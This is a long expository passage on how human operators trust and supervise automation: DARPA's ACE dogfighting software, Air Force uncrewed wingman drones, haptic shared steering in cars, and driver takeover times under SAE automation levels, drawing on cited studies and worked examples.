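DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme, which began in 2019, addressed trust directly. Its test problem was the dogfight, a close-range battle between aircraft within sight of each other. The idea was for software to fly the aircraft while the pilot managed the wider battle. Military leaders already saw the job this way. According to Defense One's *US Military Testing Whether Human Pilots Can Trust Robot Wingmen* (2019), they often compared an F-35 pilot to a team captain.

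The flying software improved quickly. In August 2020 the winner of a contest between AI programs beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. In December 2022 programs from four organisations flew a real aircraft, a modified two-seat F-16 called the X-62A, with a safety pilot on board. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but some differences between the flights and the simulations.

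In 2023 the X-62A fought practice dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour, and that the safety pilots never had to switch the software off during the dogfights. This is good evidence that the software could manoeuvre safely near another aircraft under test conditions, but weaker evidence about trust, because a safety pilot is there to watch the software and ACE's eventual pilot would be busy with other tasks.

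The team also made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights. When software changes this fast, a pilot's trust in it may be based on experience with an earlier version.

In *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022) tried to measure trust during flight. Nine pilots each took part in nine live-flight scenarios. An autonomous agent controlled the aircraft in a dogfight while the pilot worked on a mission-management task and monitored the agent. The researchers recorded whether the pilot disengaged the agent, how much the pilot looked back to check on it, and how hard the pilot was working. They compared these indicators with conventional trust ratings.

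Such measures can be collected during a dogfight, when a pilot cannot fill in a questionnaire. But each measure is ambiguous on its own. A pilot who stops checking the agent may trust it, or may be too busy with the other task to look. This is presumably why the researchers also measured workload. They acknowledged that they could not yet tell whether the trust they measured was appropriate, too high or too low.

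To do that, one also needs to know how good the software and the pilot are. *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022), a presentation from the company SoarTech, uses a rule from earlier research by Okamura and Yamada that compares the software's chance of success, the pilot's estimate of that chance, and the pilot's own chance of success. The percentages below are invented to illustrate the rule.

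| Software's chance of success | Pilot's estimate of it | Pilot's own chance of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 70% | Too much trust: the pilot leaves the software on but would do better alone |
| 80% | 60% | 70% | Too little trust: the pilot takes over but would do better to leave the software on |
| 80% | 95% | 70% | Neither: the estimate is too high, but leaving the software on is still right |

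The rule therefore ignores errors that make no difference to who should fly, which is sensible if the aim is to decide when to interrupt a busy pilot. But it leaves out self-confidence, which John Lee's pasteurisation experiments showed to be important. A pilot who correctly judges that the software has an 80 per cent chance of success will still take over if they believe their own chance is 90 per cent when it is really 70, and the rule would not count this as a problem with the pilot's trust.

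SoarTech built a virtual-reality cockpit with a display that showed the software's assessment of whether it was attacking or defending, its estimated chance of winning in the next 30 seconds, and the direction and force of its next turn. Pilots found the attack-or-defend indicator useful, though some wanted to see it only when they were on the defensive. The chance of winning was hard to calculate well enough to be useful. The software also revised its assessments several times a second, so the display had to update more slowly for people to follow it. Taylor adds that a display meant to calibrate trust must sometimes prompt the pilot to trust the software less.

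In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell (2026) report a later ACE-funded experiment on a system that helped pilots divide their attention between the autonomy and their other work. The aircraft flew real combat manoeuvres, but the autonomous agents only appeared to be in control. With the system, pilots performed their other tasks better, reported less workload and trusted the autonomy more. Whether the added trust is a benefit depends on how much the autonomy deserved, which is difficult to judge when the agents were not really flying.

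### The Collaborative Combat Aircraft

ACE put the software in the pilot's own aircraft, while the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme puts it in a separate uncrewed jet that flies with a crewed fighter. The uncrewed jet carries extra sensors and weapons, and is exposed to risks that people would otherwise face.

Two uncrewed fighters first flew in 2025, General Atomics' in August and Anduril's in October, according to AVweb's *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts*. They were then called the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A, with the Y marking a prototype. Also in October 2025, an F-22 pilot used a tablet to direct an older drone, the MQ-20, over Nevada. Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025) calls this a first for the Air Force's wingman effort. In February 2026, the YFQ-42A flew its first semi-autonomous mission, carrying out commands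 from an operator on the ground for more than four hours (Military Times, 2026).

The Air Force ordered both designs into production in June 2026, four months ahead of schedule. At the time, it expected to buy more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 in the long run, according to Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026). By September it wanted at least 500 by 2032, more than it had recently planned, Trevithick reports in *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (2026).

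The Air Force is buying the software separately. Six companies are eligible to supply it, and three of them, Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI, began competing against each other in June. The Air Force plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027 but can license software from any of the six over six years. It owns the common architecture, so it can move programs between aircraft, and it will pay a full licence fee only for software that gives operators a useful combat capability.

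This makes commercial sense, but it complicates trust. Pilots usually learn what an aircraft type can do and expect the next one of that type to do the same. With these drones, identical airframes could behave differently if they run different programs, and an update could change how a single airframe behaves. In Lee and See's terms, pilots' trust needs high functional and temporal specificity, meaning that they should trust the current version of a particular program rather than the aircraft as a whole.

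Crewed fighters flew alongside both designs in the summer of 2026 without controlling them. Then, in early October, an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A in flight. The Air Force described the pilot as an airborne "quarterback" who issued high-level tactical directives to a single drone (quoted in D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). ExecutiveGov reports that the drone performed manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks without the pilot flying it, using software that interpreted the orders and worked out how to carry them out.

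The pilot and drone work in the same slow and fast loops as Ferrell and Sheridan's supervisory control of remote arms, but the pilot's loop is slow mainly because the pilot is also flying a fighter. The drone's computer also has far more choices to make than the MIT arm did when it removed a nut.

### Correct but unexpected behaviour

Major Greg Search, a test pilot, was the first Air Force pilot to operate one of these aircraft, the YFQ-42A. Search (2026) writes in *A Rulebook for Surprises* that a single keystroke changed his job from pilot to "something like a dog handler". He had to supervise an agent, his word for software that chooses how to carry out a task, and he found that its behavior could be both correct and unexpected.

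When an ordinary autopilot does something surprising, either it has a fault or the pilot has misunderstood its settings, as in a mode error. A conventional drone that loses contact with its operator follows a fixed list of actions, so its behavior is predictable. An agent may instead find a solution that nobody anticipated. Search gives the example of a drone patrolling an area when one corner becomes unavailable. A person would change the route slightly to follow the new boundary, but the agent might cut across the corner and cover more ground. An operator who assumes that every surprise is an error would stop it and lose the extra coverage.

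Search's own experience was less encouraging. On the first live flight of one of these aircraft with the shared autonomy software, the agent had to hold an altitude and speed within a defined area. It had to work out which way to turn to stay inside, which is easy for a person or an ordinary autopilot. The aircraft made what he calls an inappropriate turn. He ordered it onto a heading the team had already planned, to reduce the chance of another unexpected turn and a collision.

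The unexpected turn, which Search judged to be wrong, shows why operators are wary of surprises but does not show that they should welcome them. His example of a helpful surprise, the patrol, is imagined. The case for tolerating surprises therefore rests on what such software should be able to do. There is little public evidence so far of how often it does this in flight.

Whether an operator should overrule a drone's surprising manoeuvres depends on how often they are mistakes and how much harm those mistakes do. Suppose that 80 out of 100 surprising manoeuvres are improvements and 20 are mistakes. Overruling all of them is worthwhile only if the average mistake does more than four times as much harm as the average improvement does good. That could easily be true if the drone is flying close to a crewed fighter, but probably not if it is patrolling alone over empty sea.

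Search wants the Air Force to write a manual to help operators make such judgements. It would cover supervising agents, whichever aircraft they fly, as existing manuals cover flight testing and evacuating patients by air. From current guidance, he argues, operators learn to approve or veto what a system does under pre-programmed rules, but not how to tell whether an agent that surprises them is "smart or broken". Telling crews only to expect the unexpected would be too vague to help.

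The manual would classify tasks by how difficult they are for the agent, which may have little to do with how difficult they are for people. A pilot with 20 years of experience supporting ground troops might struggle to switch to stealth bombing. An agent trained to support troops inside a rectangular area might adapt to a bombing mission more easily than to supporting troops inside an area of a different shape. Operators would therefore compare the day's conditions with those the agent had trained in.

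Research suggests that simulators could map how reliable an agent is at different tasks. The map would also give probabilities, so operators would not have to depend on intuition. This is a practical way to help operators adjust their trust more finely to the agent's reliability.

Producing reliable numbers will be difficult. To be 95 per cent confident that an agent makes a certain mistake less than once in 1,000 attempts, testers need about 3,000 attempts without one, because an agent that made the mistake once in 1,000 attempts would have about a 5 per cent chance of passing that test. Flight tests can't supply that many attempts for every task, so most would have to come from simulators. Search himself warns that even an agent with vast amounts of perfect training can fail because of a bug in the latest update. After an update, testers would have to decide how many of the old results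 still applied.

The last element of Search's scheme is the operator's available attention. A task that is easy for an agent under constant supervision is riskier if the pilot can send a command only once every five minutes, so the manual would rate the same task as more difficult for the same agent. Search says people often ask him how many drones he can fly at once. His answer is one if he is landing it with a joystick, and potentially hundreds if they are patrolling fixed areas.

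### Simulators and overload

Frank Kendall, Air Force secretary under President Biden, argued in July 2026 that simulations and exercises should be the next step in building trust. He said that "you have to accumulate a basis for trust over time" (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*). Heather Penney, a former F-16 pilot, made a related argument in 2022. She wanted pilots to help develop the drones from the start, and thought the drones' value in combat would depend more on how well they worked with people than on their weapons and sensors (Losey, 2022, *Air Force must build trust to add drone wingmen, report says*). The Air Force has since acted on part of this advice. In April 2026 its Experimental Operations Unit led an exercise with the YFQ-44A in which operators worked on tactics and procedures early in the programme, according to Air Force Materiel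 Command.

Test pilots trusted the ground-collision avoidance system partly because they had seen it work, which supports Kendall. Simulators can also show pilots rare failures that would be too dangerous to arrange in the air, but only if the exercises include them. A pilot who sees an agent succeed in 50 simulated missions will probably trust it more without learning where it fails. And the X-62A behaved somewhat differently in flight than in simulation, so pilots need some experience with the real aircraft too.

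Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior officer in the Air Force's acquisition office, worried more about how much a pilot can handle. At a conference on 1 December 2026 he said that operators already faced an overwhelming mental load, and that connecting the drones' sensors to the cockpit could "risk drowning people in the data". Trevithick (2026) reports in *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones* that he wanted decisions to be largely intuitive for the pilot, and compared the ideal system to a phone, which is complex inside but simple to use.

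It is unclear how many drones the Air Force expects one person to manage. Trevithick notes earlier suggestions of three to eight per crewed fighter. If each drone needed ten seconds of attention every two minutes, three would take up a quarter of the pilot's time and eight would take up two-thirds, leaving only the remainder for flying the fighter and looking for the enemy. If surprises raised the average to 15 seconds, eight drones would take up all of the pilot's time. These attention times are only illustrative, but they show that a difference of a few seconds per drone can determine whether a large formation is practical.

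Cropsey's aim is hard to reconcile with Search's. A simple display reduces the pilot's workload, but a pilot who has to judge whether a surprising turn is clever or faulty needs to know some of the reasons for it. A phone can hide its workings because the user seldom has to decide whether it is right. One compromise would be to show an explanation only when the agent does something the pilot probably doesn't expect and the consequences could be serious. Some pilots in SoarTech's trial asked for something similar when they wanted the situation indicator only while they were on the defensive. For this compromise to work, the agent would need a fairly good model of what the pilot expects, which is the problem the Pilot's Associate faced in 1986.

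### Teammate, commander or supervisor

A pilot and an uncrewed wingman are a team by the broad definition of O'Neill, McNeese and colleagues. But the Air Force wants the drone partly because, unlike a human wingman, it is acceptable to lose. Groom thought robots were harder to team with because they have nothing to lose, but that is an advantage for this purpose, as long as pilots don't expect loyalty from the drone or take risks to save it.

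"Commander" fits the October flight better. The pilot gave broad orders and left the details to the drone, and Search expects people to keep the decisions about choosing targets and using weapons even when agents can do nearly everything else. But a commander of people can count on their training and common sense. Search points out that an operator can't say of an agent, as they could of a human wingman, that "a reasonable person would assume this". A drone also can't answer for what it does, as a human subordinate can.

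For now, the pilot is best described as a supervisor with a commander's responsibility. Supervising takes more judgement than it did with a remote arm or an autopilot, because the pilot sets broader goals and the machine's methods are harder to predict.

Two developments could change this. One is a decision about who commands the drones. In *Cockpit or Command Center*, CSIS, an American defence think tank, asks whether they should obey only a pilot in a cockpit or take orders from command centres. If command centres direct them, a pilot might have to fly beside a drone and coordinate with it without being able to command it. That would be closer to working with a colleague than anything the Air Force has yet demonstrated, and the pilot would need much better information about what the drone was going to do.

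The other is the number of drones. A pilot directing eight in combat may have no time to supervise any one closely, and would have to give orders and assume that the drones will carry them out sensibly. The pilot would then be a commander in practice, whether or not the software was reliable enough to justify that much trust. The October flight did not test this, because the F-22 pilot directed only one drone.

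## Drivers who steer together with the car

A driver and a computer can turn the same steering wheel at the same time, which is much closer contact than a fighter pilot has with an uncrewed wingman directed from a distance. Engineers have studied this arrangement, called haptic shared control, in cars since the early 2000s, and simple versions are on sale as lane-keeping assistance. Engineers still disagree about whether drivers should share the steering with a computer or hand it over.

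### The horse metaphor

*The H-Metaphor as a Guideline for Vehicle Automation and Interaction* (Flemisch, Adams and colleagues, 2003), a NASA report, describes a cyclist who is late for an appointment and hurrying through a crowded park. The cyclist has to keep stopping to read a map, because it's impossible to read and steer at once. A mounted policeman in the same park can look around freely because the horse avoids trees and people by itself. The policeman still knows what the horse is doing from the feel of the saddle and reins.

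Flemisch and colleagues proposed that cars and aircraft should work with their operators much as a horse works with its rider. On a tight rein, the rider directs the horse closely. On a loose rein, the horse picks its own path while the rider attends to something else, but the rider can still feel its movements and correct them. A driver might take over the lead from the vehicle by gripping the controls firmly. Flemisch and colleagues left open whether tight and loose rein should be two separate modes or the ends of a continuous range.

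The idea was partly a response to the problems of airliner automation. In some airliners, pilots can feel only their own inputs through the stick, not the other pilot's. Conventional automation also tends to put either the pilot or the machine in control of each function, whereas a horse and rider act together.

Flemisch and colleagues acknowledged that riding takes substantial training and that horses need watching even on routine rides. They did not want a temperamental vehicle, and they did not expect engineers to match a horse's abilities soon. The metaphor also doesn't specify how hard the machine should pull, so every later designer of shared steering has had to decide that.

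### The force on the wheel

A car with haptic shared control repeats five steps:

1. Sensors measure the car's position and the shape of the road ahead.
2. The computer calculates the steering angle that would keep the car on its planned path.
3. It subtracts the wheel's actual angle from the calculated one.
4. A motor applies a torque, or turning force, in the direction that would close the gap.
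5. The driver gives way, holds the wheel still or pushes back, and the wheel settles at a new angle.

In the simplest design, the torque is proportional to the gap:

τ = K(θc − θw)

Here τ is the torque in newton-metres, θc is the computer's angle and θw is the wheel's actual angle, both in degrees. K is the gain, in newton-metres per degree. The motor acts like a spring that pulls the wheel towards a resting position that moves as the road bends. Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011), in *Haptic shared control*, call the strength of this spring the "level of haptic authority". At zero gain the driver has full manual control. If the gain is so high that the driver can't overpower the motor, the steering is in effect fully automatic.

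Suppose the computer's angle is straight ahead, but the driver wants to hold the wheel at 10 degrees to avoid a pothole. With a gain of 0.2, the driver has to resist 2 newton-metres. On a wheel 38 centimetres across, that is about the pull of a one-kilogram weight hanging from the side of the rim. Doubling the gain to 0.4 doubles the torque to 4 newton-metres.

The driver's arms also behave rather like a spring, loose when relaxed and stiff when tense. If their stiffness is D and the driver is aiming for an angle θd, the wheel settles where the two torques balance:

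θw = (Kθc + Dθd) / (K + D)

With a gain of 0.2 and equally stiff arms, the wheel in the pothole example settles at 5 degrees, halfway between the two angles. If the driver tenses up and D rises to 0.8, it settles at 8 degrees. This calculation leaves out friction and the tyres' tendency to straighten the wheel, but it shows that the same motor can overpower a relaxed driver yet have little effect on a tense one.

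Averaging the driver's and the computer's steering angles can cause a crash when they try to pass an obstacle on opposite sides. If the driver steers 10 degrees left, the computer steers 10 degrees right, and both hold the wheel with equal stiffness, the car goes straight into the obstacle. Averaging is usually safe when the two are following slightly different lines through the same bend.

The driver can learn from the torque which way the computer's angle lies and roughly how far away it is. The body can react to a force very quickly. In one experiment that Abbink and colleagues describe, drivers avoiding a sudden obstacle responded at least 100 milliseconds sooner with haptic guidance than without it. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels almost three metres in that time.

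However, drivers can't tell from the torque alone why the system is pulling. A pull to the left feels the same whether the road bends left or the camera has misread a line. Some systems also raise the gain near the edge of the lane, so a stronger pull can mean either that the driver's steering differs more from the computer's or that the difference is more urgent. When there is no pull, the driver may be steering as the computer would, or the system may be off. De Winter and colleagues mention that Volvo's system needs status lights for this reason.

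### When guidance becomes a struggle

A system that follows only one path treats a deliberate lane change as an error. As the driver pushes harder and the car moves further from that path, the motor pushes back harder. In 2005 Griffiths and Gillespie found that haptic guidance improved lane-following by at least 30 per cent and reduced the need to watch the road by about 29 per cent. But when they put objects in the middle of the path, drivers with guidance worked harder and hit more objects than drivers steering alone.

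Abbink and colleagues describe a system that changes its planned path when the driver pushes firmly enough towards the next lane. To the driver, this feels like pushing the car over a small hill, and using the indicator makes the hill less steep. Designers could instead switch the guidance off whenever the driver indicates, but drivers sometimes forget to indicate.

One proposed system for sudden obstacles weakens the spring around the angle that leads to a collision. In very urgent cases the stiffness can become negative, so the wheel tends to tip away from that angle to one side or the other. The motor doesn't favour either side until the driver chooses one, and then it helps to complete the turn, which avoids the averaging problem. In a simulator, drivers using the system crashed less often and used less effort than drivers steering alone.

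Another approach is to adjust the strength of the steering guidance to the driver. Wang, Suga and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Adaptive and Fixed Shared Steering Control on Distracted Driver Behavior*, measured forearm muscle activity in 18 people making double lane changes in a simulator. Guidance that adapted to this activity reduced workload and the risk of leaving the lane for both attentive and distracted drivers, compared with fixed guidance and with manual steering. With fixed guidance, distracted drivers tended to loosen their grip and follow the wheel, which is safe only if the computer steers correctly.

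### Shared control compared with manual driving

The table compares shared control with a person steering alone in three experiments. *Does haptic steering guidance instigate speeding?* (Melman, de Winter and Abbink, 2017) reports the speed results and the lane-keeping results for a narrow road. *Should drivers be operating within an automation-free bandwidth?* (Petermeijer, Abbink and de Winter) reports the results for a wider road, from a simulator test of 32 people. The obstacle results come from a 2011 experiment by Mulder and Abbink, which *Buzz Buzz* (2026) summarises.

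| Measure | Manual control | Haptic shared control |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the lane centre, narrow road | 8.7 cm | 7.4 cm |
| Average distance from the lane centre, wider road | 23 cm | 14 or 16 cm, depending on the guidance |
| Obstacles hit, with 1.4 seconds until contact | 21.2% | 15.2% |
| Average speed | 105.7 km/h | 113.3 km/h |

An improvement of just over a centimetre on the narrow road matters little by itself. The reduction in collisions is more important, but drivers with guidance also went faster, and they seem to have given up some of the added safety to do so. A car travelling at 113.3 kilometres an hour has about 15 per cent more energy in a crash than one at 105.7.

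Melman and colleagues found two ways to prevent this. One version of the guidance faded out at high speed, and another acted only when the car was about to stray outside a set band. With either version, people kept to the lane better than in manual control and did not drive significantly faster. However, Petermeijer and colleagues found that drivers performed better and were more satisfied with continuous guidance than with guidance that acts only outside a band, although continuous guidance led to more conflict over the wheel and to after-effects when it stopped.

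### What happens when the automation fails

The main advantage claimed for shared control should appear when the computer makes a mistake. Flemisch, Kelsch and colleagues tested this in *Cooperative Control and Active Interfaces for Vehicle Assistance and Automation* (2008). Ten people drove along a winding road in a moving simulator, using a force-feedback stick instead of a steering wheel. In the tight-rein setting the stick gave weak guidance. In the loose-rein setting it gave strong guidance, but drivers still had to add a little force in bends. In the fully automated setting they could let go.

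Automation freed a lot of attention. People completed an average of 35.2 visual search tasks when the car drove itself, compared with 6.6 when they drove manually. At the end of each person's last run, the automation failed in a bend. All five drivers who had been using full automation left the road, while the five in the loose-rein setting stayed on it, though some strayed briefly into the opposite lane.

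If the two settings were equally dangerous, a split this complete would happen by chance only about once in 126 experiments, so the result is striking despite the small numbers. But the drivers using full automation were allowed to take their hands off the stick, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have done if they had held it while supervising. De Winter and colleagues describe the failure as silent, but a warning sounded. That makes the result worse for full automation, because its drivers did not recover in time even with a warning.

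For a closer comparison, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, had 24 people in a simulator overtake slower vehicles on a two-lane rural road with oncoming traffic. The car held a speed of 50 kilometres an hour and steered along a recorded path. At some point in every automated run, that path led towards a motorcyclist, and no warning sounded.

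Each person drove one manual run as a baseline, then four runs with shared control and four with traded control. In the traded runs, the motor stopped steering as soon as the driver applied more than 0.2 newton-metres, and began to take over again once the driver had stayed below that level for more than a second.

With shared control, drivers reacted sooner to the failures (by 1.33 standard deviations), used less peak force (by 0.57) and kept a longer minimum time to collision (by 0.35). The researchers had also expected less conflict between the driver's torque and the motor's, but found no clear difference.

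The large difference in reaction time calls for some caution because George and colleagues defined a reaction differently in each mode. They counted it when the driver gained authority over the steering in traded control, and when the driver's torque began to conflict with the motor's in shared control. Time to collision, which means the same thing in both modes, showed a smaller advantage. The participants were aged 23 to 36, knew that the automation might fail, and met a failure in every automated run. George and colleagues call the results preliminary and did not use the most advanced version of either mode.

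Drivers also rated how well the car understood their intentions. They gave lower ratings when its steering torque conflicted more with their own, although the car followed a fixed path and had no model of the driver. A well-tuned motor can therefore make such a car feel like a cooperative partner. One participant felt less responsible when the shared wheel seemed to force certain moves, which is a drawback if the driver is still legally responsible.

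### After the guidance stops

Drivers have to adjust when guidance disappears, even without a dangerous error. Flemisch and colleagues describe an early lane-keeping system that supplied about 80 per cent of the force needed to stay on the road. If it stopped, the driver would suddenly have to supply five times as much force as before.

Over the longer term, people who learn with guidance may come to depend on it. To study this, Shen, Yu and colleagues taught 48 people to drive a simulated racing car (*Cyber Racing Coach*, 2025). One group trained alone, another had full steering assistance throughout, and a third had assistance that faded as they improved. Everyone took a test without assistance before the 25 training runs and another after them, following a ten-minute break. The score, out of 100, combined how much of the lap they completed, how fast they drove and how well they stayed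 on the track.

| Training | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 43.5 | 68.0 |
| Full assistance | 39.2 | 63.4 |
| Fading assistance | 49.6 | 86.8 |

By the end of training, the group with full assistance scored about 95, but its score fell to 63.4 without the assistance. This group improved about as much as people who practised alone. The group with fading assistance improved most and completed every lap of the final test.

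At full strength, however, the system cancelled the driver's own torque, so people in that group could hardly influence the wheel. Their result is better evidence about being steered by the car than about sharing control with it. Nobody trained with constant, moderate guidance, which is closer to what a lane-keeping system provides. The experiment shows that people can learn from shared control if the help fades, but it did not test whether years of ordinary lane-keeping assistance would erode their skill.

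### The debate over sharing and trading

De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink debated in front of their students for ten years whether drivers should share control with the automation or trade it back and forth, and published the debate in 2022. Abbink, who favours sharing, argues first that drivers who are responsible for stepping in whenever the automation fails should stay physically involved in steering. He thinks trading control works in airliners because pilots are highly trained, work in pairs and usually have time to respond. Drivers have none of these advantages. He would accept trading once a manufacturer takes responsibility for the car while it drives itself.

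De Winter replies that shared control offers small benefits, in tasks that automation already does better than people. If the goal is accurate lane-keeping, the driver doesn't need to hold the wheel. He also argues that sharing control has many of the same problems as trading it, including faster driving and possible loss of skill, and adds a struggle over the wheel. In response to the horse comparison, he points out that riding is difficult and dangerous. In a study of cars on the market, drivers trusted lane-keeping assistance less than adaptive cruise control, partly because it was uncomfortable.

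De Winter's main objection to shared control is that a fallible driver can still affect the steering. He supports it with a simulator experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues on emergency steering around a pedestrian. In the traded version, the computer disconnected the steering wheel and steered alone. De Winter assumes that the computer steers correctly in 99 per cent of emergencies and into oncoming traffic in the other 1 per cent. On that assumption, he expects 1,000 emergencies to lead to 10 collisions with traded control, 55 with strong haptic guidance and 228 with weak guidance. Most of the extra collisions would happen when the computer steers correctly and the driver steers wrongly.

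This is a good argument for automatic emergency steering, but a weaker one for trading control on an ordinary journey. The calculation covers only emergencies that have already begun and leaves out those the automation creates by steering wrongly in normal traffic. Abbink expects an engaged driver to prevent the latter. De Winter accuses Abbink of removing a counterexample by leaving emergency systems out of the comparison.

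Petermeijer found gaps in both arguments. He described a test-track experiment in which the same automation steered a car uncomfortably close to a parked one. With traded control, the automation switched off when drivers took over. With shared control, drivers could correct the path while it stayed on, but they had to push against the wheel. They preferred shared control, though either experience could annoy people enough that they stopped using the system. He also objected to de Winter's point that human error causes most crashes, because the law makes drivers responsible for controlling the car, so crashes will usually count as their errors.

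### Does complexity settle it?

The three agreed on the hypothesis that the answer depends on how complex the driving environment is. Under this hypothesis, trading control suits simple, structured roads, where the car can give plenty of warning or bring itself to safety. Sharing control suits moderately complex roads, where the automation's limits are harder to predict. In the most complex places, such as a crowded city centre, the driver should steer alone.

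The experiment by George and colleagues gives it some support, since overtaking in the face of oncoming traffic is a reasonable example of medium complexity, and sharing did better there. But they used only one kind of road, so their results can't show whether trading would do better on a simpler one. The winding road in the 2008 experiment was fairly simple, and every driver who had handed over control ran off the road when the automation failed. A simple road therefore favours trading only if the automation seldom fails there, or fails with enough warning.

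It may be more useful to count errors than to classify roads. Let e be the number of steering errors the automation makes over some distance, and s and t the fractions that drivers catch when sharing and trading. Let d be the number of extra errors that drivers introduce by sharing the wheel. If all these errors are equally serious, sharing is safer when:

e(s − t) > d

Suppose the automation makes ten errors, and drivers catch nine of them when sharing the steering but six when trading it. Sharing then prevents three more errors than trading, so it is worthwhile if drivers add only one error of their own. If better automation makes just one error over the same distance, sharing prevents only 0.3 more on average, and trading is safer. People may also become less watchful as automation improves, but even if drivers caught no errors when trading, sharing would prevent only 0.9 more on average,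 slightly less than the one error it adds.

These numbers are invented, and the hardest one to measure is probably s, the fraction of errors that drivers catch when sharing. The runs in the experiment by George and colleagues lasted less than two minutes, and every automated run included a failure, so drivers had a good reason to pay attention. Petermeijer warned that after long use, drivers might keep their hands on the wheel but stop paying attention. In that case s could fall close to t, and sharing would lose most of its advantage.

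## Drivers who supervise the car, 2015 to 2026

In October 2015 Tesla released Autopilot, a software update that let some of its cars steer, accelerate and brake by themselves on the motorway. The driver had to watch the computer steer and correct its mistakes, rather than share the steering as with a haptic wheel. Bainbridge thought people do this kind of supervision badly. By 2026 similar systems could handle junctions and city streets, and taxis in several American cities drove with nobody at the wheel.

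### The SAE levels

SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, sorts driving automation into six levels. The person in the driver's seat needs to know who has to watch the road and who is the fallback, meaning whoever must act when the system can't continue. The table gives the answers from *J3016* (2021), the SAE standard that defines the levels.

| Level | What the system does | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback |
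|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most warns or intervenes briefly | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | Does all the driving in certain conditions | System | Driver, when the system asks |
| 4 | Does all the driving in certain conditions | System | System |
| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a person could | System | System |

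At level 2 the driver must watch the road constantly, because the system may make a mistake without warning. This means staying alert while doing very little. At level 3 the driver may look away, and reading a book, which would be misuse at level 2, may be a use the designers intended. The driver must still take over when the system alerts them. Under the standard, the system should keep driving for at least several seconds after the alert, but the driver has to work out quickly what is happening on a road they have not been watching.

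The levels describe the driver's role, not how capable the car is. A level 3 system may only follow slow traffic on a motorway. Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), can drive through a city, but it is level 2 because the driver has to supervise it. Drivers who judge a car by what it can do may easily misunderstand their role.

### How long a takeover takes

Most takeover experiments concern level 3. A typical participant reads or watches a video in a simulator until the car asks them to drive. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on the subject. It defines takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first deliberate input. Researchers usually detect that input when the wheel turns more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves more than 10 per cent of its travel.

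*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 studies of how long drivers take to resume control from an automated car. The average was 2.72 seconds, but averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Times also varied widely between drivers in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds among 26 people tested at a simulated 70 miles an hour with no emergency ahead. At that speed a car travels about 85 metres in 2.72 seconds and 800 metres in 25.7.

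Drivers are slower to take back control if they are holding a device or doing something that needs their eyes, as Zhang and colleagues found, or if the takeover request is only visual. They are quicker if the situation is urgent or they have already been through a takeover in the same experiment. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. Age had no consistent effect.

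Each extra second of warning adds 0.2 to 0.3 seconds to the takeover time, according to *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021). A slower takeover is not necessarily worse, because drivers seem to use some of the extra time to look around. With very little warning they react fast but often overreact, and with too much they may treat the request as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues suggest that the car should predict how long a particular driver will need and add a margin.

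Designers can't rely on the average either, because it hides the unusually slow drivers, who are the ones involved in collisions, as Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving*. Simulator results may not apply directly to real roads. In 1,143 takeovers in real cars, which Liang and colleagues also discuss, the average takeover time was only 1.14 seconds.

At level 2, the system often issues no takeover request, because the driver has to notice the problem. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads. They studied 6,206 takeovers in which the car was keeping its lane or following another vehicle, leaving out turns, lane changes and stops at traffic lights. In 65.6 per cent of those that involved braking or steering, the driver began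 to act before the system switched off.

Many of these drivers were evidently paying attention, but taking control did not immediately end the danger. In 2,031 cases the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. Wang and Zhou calculated the time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed, so a 30-metre gap closing at 10 metres a second leaves three seconds. In 78.5 per cent of these cases, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off, so a car that stops checking for danger as soon as the driver takes over stops too early.

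Wang and Zhou also found that takeovers were more likely when the car approached the vehicle ahead more aggressively than their model of a human driver would have. Drivers seem to take over when the car drives differently from how they would. The recordings came from cars fitted with openpilot, an open-source driving system that can also log a factory system's behaviour. People who install it are probably more interested in automation than most drivers.

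### Attention over weeks of use

Most takeover experiments are too short to show how people behave once they are used to a system. Ian Reagan and colleagues, in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), lent cars to 20 people for a month. Ten had a Volvo that could hold both its lane and its distance from the car in front. By the end of the month, these drivers were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as looking at a phone, while using the system.

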